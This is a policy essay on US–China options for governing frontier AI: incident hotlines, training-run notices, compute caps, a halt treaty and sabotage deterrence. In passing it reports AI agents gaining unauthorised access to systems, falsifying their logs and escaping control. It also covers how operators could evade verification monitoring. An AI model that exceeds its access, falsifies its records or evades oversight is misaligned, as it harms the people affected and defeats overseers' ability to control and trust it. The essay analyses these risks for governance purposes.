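Experts disagree about what should trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that one trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's criterion but might not be serious enough to meet Chan's.

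Triolo's test is better for an early warning, since nobody may know in the first few hours how much harm an intrusion has done. But it could produce so many calls that officials stop taking them seriously. Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, has proposed sorting AI risks into graded levels, and a similar scale could make both tests workable. Technical staff could exchange messages about any unauthorised access, while ministers would speak only after serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders.

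Whatever the scale, each government would first have to require its own companies to report incidents. If an American hotline official learned about a company's mistake from the newspapers, the official could tell China little beyond what was already public.

A state could also use the channel to lie by blaming a deliberate attack on a runaway agent. Even an honest company might give a wrong account, because agents can falsify their logs, as they did in July. To support its account, the caller could offer to shut the agents down while the other side watched the intrusion stop. A deliberate attacker could do the same, but would have to give up the attack. The shutdown would also reveal much less than handing over the model or its internal records.

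Earlier hotlines have a mixed record. War on the Rocks notes that the United States used its 1963 line to Moscow to prevent misunderstandings during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and that Barack Obama used the American-Russian system in 2016 to warn Putin about election interference. But China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then used it little, according to UA.News. China could likewise stop answering an AI hotline during the kind of crisis it was meant for.

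The dialogue is less urgent and could succeed with modest results. Officials could compare recent incidents and explain how their companies test models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET told VOA that a conversation about risks was the "low-hanging fruit". But talks can also become an end in themselves. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks this year's summits served Beijing's goal "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". A published definition of an incident and a successful test call would be better evidence of progress than another meeting.

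### Advance notice of large training runs

Advance notice would let each government know about large training runs in the other country but would not stop them. Before anyone in its territory began a run above an agreed size, a government would tell the other the start date, expected length and approximate size. It would not have to reveal the code, data or purpose.

If China had 30 days' notice that an American company would start a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have at least 130 days before the model was finished. It could use the time to fix vulnerable software or ask questions through the dialogue. It still would not know how capable the model would be, because compute figures do not account for gains in efficiency and post-training.

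A rival could detect a false notice fairly early at a known site. If a state declared a ten-day training run but secretly continued it for 100 days, a rival able to monitor the site's electricity use would see the discrepancy on day 11, with 90 days left. The operator could claim that the chips were now serving users, so the rival would also need sensors on the chips or some way to check what they were computing. An undeclared run spread across small sites could go unnoticed until somebody used the model.

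Under the Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, European and North American states announce larger military exercises in advance and share information about their forces. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing this information, which shows how easily a state can leave a voluntary arrangement. But according to War on the Rocks, a departure from expected behaviour can itself be an early warning. If China had announced its large training runs for two years and then stopped, American analysts would have a reason to look more closely.

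Washington would also need a reliable way to learn about American training runs. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. A new reporting rule would be a sensible first step even without a treaty, because the government needs the same information to supervise American AI companies.

The exchange would be unequal at first, since the United States trains more of the largest models and would have more to announce. It would fit Bessent's stated aim of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two countries, though he was talking about incidents. China has shown no interest in making its missile launch notices to the United States regular, so it might also resist regular notices about AI. A trial in which the notices gave very few details would require less of both sides than a treaty and might show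 whether their monitoring could confirm the notices.

### A cap or a slower pace

A cap keeps training runs below a fixed size. Pacing lets the limit rise, but more slowly than companies would otherwise increase the size of their runs.

The delay from either approach depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If a treaty limits compute to doubling each year, effective compute still grows sixfold. A thousandfold increase in effective compute would then take about 3.9 years instead of 2.6 (log 1,000 ÷ log of the annual growth factor).

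| Rule | Annual growth in effective compute | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 15-fold | 2.6 |
| Compute may double each year | Sixfold | 3.9 |
| Compute stays fixed | Threefold | 6.3 |

Letting compute double each year would therefore delay a thousandfold increase by about 16 months. The delay would be longer if efficiency gains depend on ever larger runs, and shorter if AI itself speeds up the research. Unless people used that time to test models, protect computer networks or improve the agreement, they would face the same danger a little later.

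In the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Asking for the means to slow down is less than committing to do so.

Amodo builds verification tools, so it benefits if governments want them. It suggests that they could prove narrow claims, such as that a cluster only runs finished models or that training follows agreed code and data. It is building a pilot that re-runs samples of work from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. At a startup called Lucid Computing, a government-funded team of attackers tries to deceive the monitoring on racks of H100 servers and publishes its failures as well as its successes. These tests address the problem of an operator trying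 to cheat, though a few racks are much easier to monitor than a data centre.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed in September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to having the evaluators regardless of what others did, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment.

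Evaluators inside a company could have the deep access that METR considers necessary to find out whether a model is hiding bad behaviour. They might also notice a large training run before it finished. But China would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies, and Chinese companies have made no matching promise. A leading company may like a limit that keeps its competitors behind, so its support should count for somewhat less than that of a company the limit would hurt.

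If one state broke a cap, the other would naturally respond by resuming its own growth, and the sooner it learned of the breach, the less it would fall behind. If China discovers a forbidden 100-day American run on day 50 and immediately starts an equal run with chips it already has, it will finish 50 days behind. If it finds out only after the model is complete, it will be at least 100 days behind. A state that keeps enough chips ready can therefore tolerate later detection, but those chips would also make it easier for that state to cheat.

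### Halting frontier development

The draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go much further. It would stop the development of superintelligence until people could proceed without catastrophic risk, but let them keep using existing AI that is safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ limit considered earlier. The treaty would also restrict research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

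States would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. A group of exactly 16 could do the following amount of work in a year at 40 percent of capacity:

16 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

One group just small enough to avoid registration would therefore need about five years to reach the banned size. But 19 such groups could reach it in 100 days if they managed to train together, using about 0.4 megawatts in total. Satellites would not detect them, so inspectors would depend on tracking the chips from the factory and on people who reported the project.

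Baker and colleagues assume a price of $30,000 per chip, which puts 16 H100s at $480,000. Many universities and ordinary companies would own enough to be covered. The world's 20.2 million frontier chips could form more than 1.2 million groups of 16, so even a basic register would be a huge task.

The research restrictions would be even harder to enforce. A halt needs them because better methods would gradually let permitted training runs produce more dangerous models. But a small group can develop an idea without a large computing cluster, and inspectors would have to interview researchers about work that also has harmless uses. According to the draft, the agreement would probably be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but advances in AI could weaken it, and governments do not yet have the political will.

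A breach could lead to trade restrictions and other sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would allow states to sabotage a project by cyberattack or destroy its hardware by force. Such measures might deter a small country, but using them against the United States or China would be extremely dangerous because either could respond with nuclear weapons.

The case for a halt depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to escape control and how much warning people would get. If the first serious failure could kill everyone, a cap that only slows development is too weak. If developers can find and correct dangerous behaviour in increasingly capable models, a halt would give up medical and economic benefits for little extra safety. A state that cheated successfully would also gain a larger advantage under a halt than under a cap, because everyone else would have stopped.

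### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can restrain one another without such a treaty. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states avoid attacking because both would be destroyed. Their argument has three main steps:

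1. A state would treat a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its survival.
2. It could sabotage the project more easily than the rival could protect it.
3. A rival that expected sabotage would therefore hold back.

A state could begin the sabotage by spying on a rival's training run and secretly interfering with it. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, so it does not depend on a treaty.

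Deterrence still requires much of the same knowledge as a treaty, because the threatening state has to know where the project is and when to act. But it can work with less information, since the rival only has to believe that a bid for dominance would probably be discovered. The threatening state does not have to account for 97 percent of every data centre's chip time.

Sabotage requires better information than a treaty does about how close the rival is to a breakthrough. A treaty can forbid a training run because of its size, but a state considering sabotage has to judge whether the run would give the rival dominance. Acting too early could start a conflict over an ordinary commercial model. Waiting until the model is finished may be too late, because the rival can copy the weights to another site.

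Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Suppose also that its spies would report alarming signs in 80 percent of cases where the rival was close and in 10 percent of cases where it was not. After an alarming report, the chance that the rival is close would be about 30 percent (0.04 ÷ 0.135), so about seven in ten attacks ordered on such reports would be mistakes. Under a treaty, the government could ask for an inspection before deciding whether to attack.

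Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that a state should start with minor sabotage, which would do less harm if it were mistaken. This is reasonable, but minor sabotage might not stop a determined rival. They could also answer that a state could threaten every very large cluster and avoid judging which one was dangerous. That would make ordinary data centres targets and encourage developers to move their most important work to smaller, hidden sites.

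Secret sabotage would also make the incident channel less useful. If China knew that the United States might interfere with its training runs, it would have less reason to believe an American official who blamed an intrusion on runaway agents. An open attack could bring retaliation against the attacker's own data centres or something worse. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, KJZZ reported. If he enforces that, almost any physical attack on a new American data centre would take place on American soil.

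Threats of sabotage may still discourage the most reckless projects. They are much less suited to slowing gradual progress, because no single training run would clearly justify an attack. A state might face a superior rival after a long series of runs that each seemed too small to fight over.

### What each government wants

Trump wants to reduce shared dangers without slowing American development. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After Shenzhen he promised joint safeguards but also said "Whoever wins SI wins", quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous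 Chinese models, The Straits Times reported.

Xi speaks more readily about control and safety, but China is also competing. Its latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington appears to want the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its advantage. A cap that preserved this advantage would confirm China's suspicion that American limits on AI are a trap.

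Export controls are therefore likely to come up in any negotiation over limits. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day of the summit. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

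China can also bargain with its exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. It had suspended a ban on exporting them to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The wider trade truce needs to be extended by 10 January. An analyst quoted in the report expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls, so Trump may soon find it harder to offer China better chips in exchange for inspections.

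Such an exchange could make sense for both sides, because China would gain computing power and inspectors could register the new chips from the start. The risk for Washington is that every chip it sells also increases what China could do in secret. A 100-day run at 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 28,900 of the chips assumed earlier. Registration would have to work before large deliveries began, and China would probably want American chips registered too.

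Beijing may also want American chips less than American negotiators hope. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence, yet Bessent told CNBC that China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own. Trump has suggested allowing sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. By then China might need them less, though Bessent thinks its chip industry is many years behind.

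These positions leave room for talks but very little for a treaty. In an AFP report republished by The Straits Times, Chan said that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to discuss AI, but that an arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up, which gives neither country much reason to stop.

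### When the leader would gain from a limit

A leading state should accept a limit if the danger it avoids outweighs what it gives up. Put simply, the limit is worthwhile for the leader if

Δr × D > L + cK

Here Δr is the reduction in the chance of a disaster, D is the harm from the disaster, and L is the value of the lead that the leader would give up under the limit. The variable c is the chance that the rival cheats without being caught, and K is the harm to the leader if that happens.

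Suppose giving up the lead is a loss of 1, a disaster is a loss of 50, and there is a 10 percent chance of cheating, which is a loss of 5. To be worthwhile, the limit has to reduce the chance of disaster by more than 3 percentage points (1.5 ÷ 50). If giving up the lead is a loss of 10, the reduction has to exceed 21 points. These values are all invented, but they show why two officials who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about a treaty, because one may value the American lead much more than the other.

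How much of the lead would disappear depends on the design of the limit. Suppose the leader trains its models with 10²⁷ FLOP and the follower with 10²⁶. If both accept a cap of 10²⁷ and the follower increases its training runs fivefold a year, it will reach the leader's level in about 17 months. The leader would keep some advantage if its methods were better or it had more chips to run its models. It could keep more by continuing to restrict chip sales, but those restrictions would make China regard the cap as a trap.

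A leader has less to lose by accepting a limit if its advantage is already disappearing. A company may gain only a few months by racing ahead if others can soon steal or distil its model, or if a rival is about to overtake it. But a rival that expects to take the lead would have less interest in a limit.

Both states could gain from an agreement if they believed that the greatest danger came from AI that neither could control, whoever built it. The channel's history suggests that incidents can change governments' views on this faster than diplomatic arguments can. In Geneva, Chinese officials dismissed the risk of runaway AI, but after Mythos and the escape of OpenAI's agents, both governments agreed that they needed a way to warn each other. A more serious incident might persuade them to accept a limit, unless each concluded that it needed better AI to protect itself from the other's.
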